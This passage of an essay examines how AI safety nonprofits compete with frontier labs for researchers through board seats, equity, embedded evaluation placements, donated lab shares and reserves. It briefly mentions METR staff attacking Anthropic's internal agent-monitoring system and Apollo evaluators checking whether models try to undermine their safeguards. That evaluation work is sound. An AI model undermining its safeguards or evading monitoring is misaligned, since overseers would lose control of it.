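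Apollo has set up some protection against this. It reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who can put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI. But these seats make up only a third of a three- or six-person board, so the other directors can outvote them. Apollo is also keeping its research separate from the product team, and philanthropic funders still pay for some of the research.

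Luthien's founders hold shares with seven votes each. If every other share has one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but only as long as the founders stay committed to it.

A nonprofit that converts to a company that can issue shares might keep staff who would otherwise leave for an employer that offers equity. But these shares also vest over time, which gives staff another reason to stay when their research agenda fails.

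### Working inside a lab without joining it

Some researchers want access to a lab's data and models more than its money. Fabien Roger, for instance, found Anthropic's internal data more useful than he had expected. Nonprofits can now get some of this access for researchers they still employ.

In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR now plans to do this kind of work regularly. Its cyberforensics staff will spend up to several weeks at a time inside a lab, probably with one to four colleagues. Between visits, they will develop methods and tools, write up results and help hire more people.

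Other groups are starting similar placements. In September, leaders of frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI then signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards.

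NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first placements look much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, offered in September. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can study a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and it doesn't consider the access comparable to an employee's.

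Even limited access to the newest models removes one reason to leave a nonprofit. It can also reduce lock-in, because a researcher who tests her method on those models may learn two years sooner that it doesn't work.

But a placement could also help a researcher get a job at the company, because employers rely heavily on references from people they trust, and six weeks in OpenAI's offices could produce several. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period usually makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. On the illustrative pay gap, a one-year wait would cost a researcher $475,000, which might discourage some good people from doing placements.

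The lab also has some control over the research. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, can screen them for conflicts of interest, and decides on requests for more access. A nonprofit that depends on placements may start to choose research questions and staff that it expects a lab to approve. Transluce limits this risk by promising to publish which requests OpenAI refused. It also takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR says it hasn't accepted payment from frontier labs for evaluations either, though it uses their models for free.

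These placements work like secondments, in which employees work at another organization for a time but keep their old jobs. Nobody seems to have set up a formal version for researchers who want to be employed by a lab for a year. A nonprofit could promise them their jobs back, much as some universities let professors keep a position while they work in industry.

A right to return makes leaving less risky, so more people would probably leave at first. Suppose 4 researchers now leave a nonprofit for good each year. If a right to return led 6 to leave and 3 to come back, the yearly loss would fall to 3, but if only 1 came back, it would rise to 5. The larger loss is quite likely, because a researcher who returned after one year would forfeit $1.2 million in unvested shares under the grant assumed earlier.

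A lab could let its staff take leave to work at a nonprofit while their shares continue to vest. Redwood might get experienced researchers this way while paying only their salaries. METR couldn't use them to assess that lab, because they would own shares in it.

### Gifts from people the labs made rich

A higher share price makes a lab's offers harder for nonprofits to match, because the same fraction of the company is worth more. It also makes the lab's founders and employees richer, and some of them donate to the nonprofits that compete with it for researchers.

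The planned donations are far larger than current safety funding. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is 800 times what Coefficient Giving's technical team granted in 2025. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs.

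Most of this money won't go to AI safety, and none of it is certain. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and donors are also interested in global health and animal welfare. The lock-up will delay many employees' gifts. Still, if 1% of the money the founders pledged reached safety nonprofits over ten years, they would receive $112 million a year.

Gifts of shares could in principle keep pace with the pay gap. In a hypothetical example, a nonprofit closes the full gap for its 20 researchers using only donated Anthropic shares, a fixed number each year. The gaps come from the earlier illustration.

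| Share price | Cost of closing the gap | Value of the gifts | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | $5.5 million | $4.75 million | −$0.75 million |
| Stays the same | $9.5 million | $9.5 million | 0 |
| Doubles | $17.5 million | $19 million | $1.5 million |

The gifts nearly cover the cost in every case, but this works only if staff pay rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. That would give METR's evaluators almost the same conflict of interest as owning the shares. If the nonprofit promises fixed salaries instead and the share price halves, it still owes $9.5 million but has only half the money.

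Nonprofits also need grantmakers to decide who gets the money. Coefficient Giving's technical team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 as its staff tripled, and thought the grants' quality had stayed about the same. In late 2025 it had three people investigating grants, or about $47 million each. At that rate, granting another $1 billion a year would take about 21 more investigators. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious grantmaking work for AI safety. Many of the new investigators would need the research judgement that labs and nonprofits are also trying to hire for, so more money could worsen the shortage of senior people.

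Some people in the field fear that donors who made their money at Anthropic will favor technical research that suits the company and neglect campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. Donors could have this influence without insisting on anything, because applicants can guess what a former Anthropic employee would like to read. Even a nonprofit director who has never considered a lab job might adjust the agenda to suit these donors.

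Current funding isn't very diverse either. In early 2025, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, through Coefficient Giving, and many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, though the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. Thousands of employees giving separately might disagree with one another more than a single foundation's staff do. They can also pay for political lobbying, which a private foundation mostly can't.

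METR accepts gifts from individual lab employees but excludes senior decision-makers and keeps the total below half of its funding. This policy limits the influence of any one company's staff but still leaves a lot of exposure to that company's share price. A nonprofit with a $20 million budget and $9 million of such gifts would lose $4.5 million if the gifts halved in value, enough to pay 11 researchers $395,000 each.

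AI safety funding has collapsed before. In 2022, a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began giving large sums to the field. By one rough recollection, it doubled the money available, and people quit well-paid jobs to start new organizations. FTX failed within months, and funding fell back to about its old level, with many more people competing for it.

Anthropic is a very different company, with large revenues and publicly traded shares, but its share price can still fall a long way. The founders' pledge lost about $12 billion in value between the first two closing prices after the listing. A large fall would reduce gifts to nonprofits at the same time as it left the labs with less to offer new staff, and perhaps fewer jobs. Nonprofit researchers would then lose the option of moving to a lab just when their employers were most likely to cut posts, and those with a failing research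 agenda would have the most reason to defend it.

Nonprofits can reduce this risk by selling donated shares immediately and building a reserve before they raise salaries. Two years' pay for 20 researchers at $395,000 a year comes to $15.8 million. METR might be able to raise that much, but a five-person group that already struggles to pay salaries of $150,000 probably can't build a two-year reserve.
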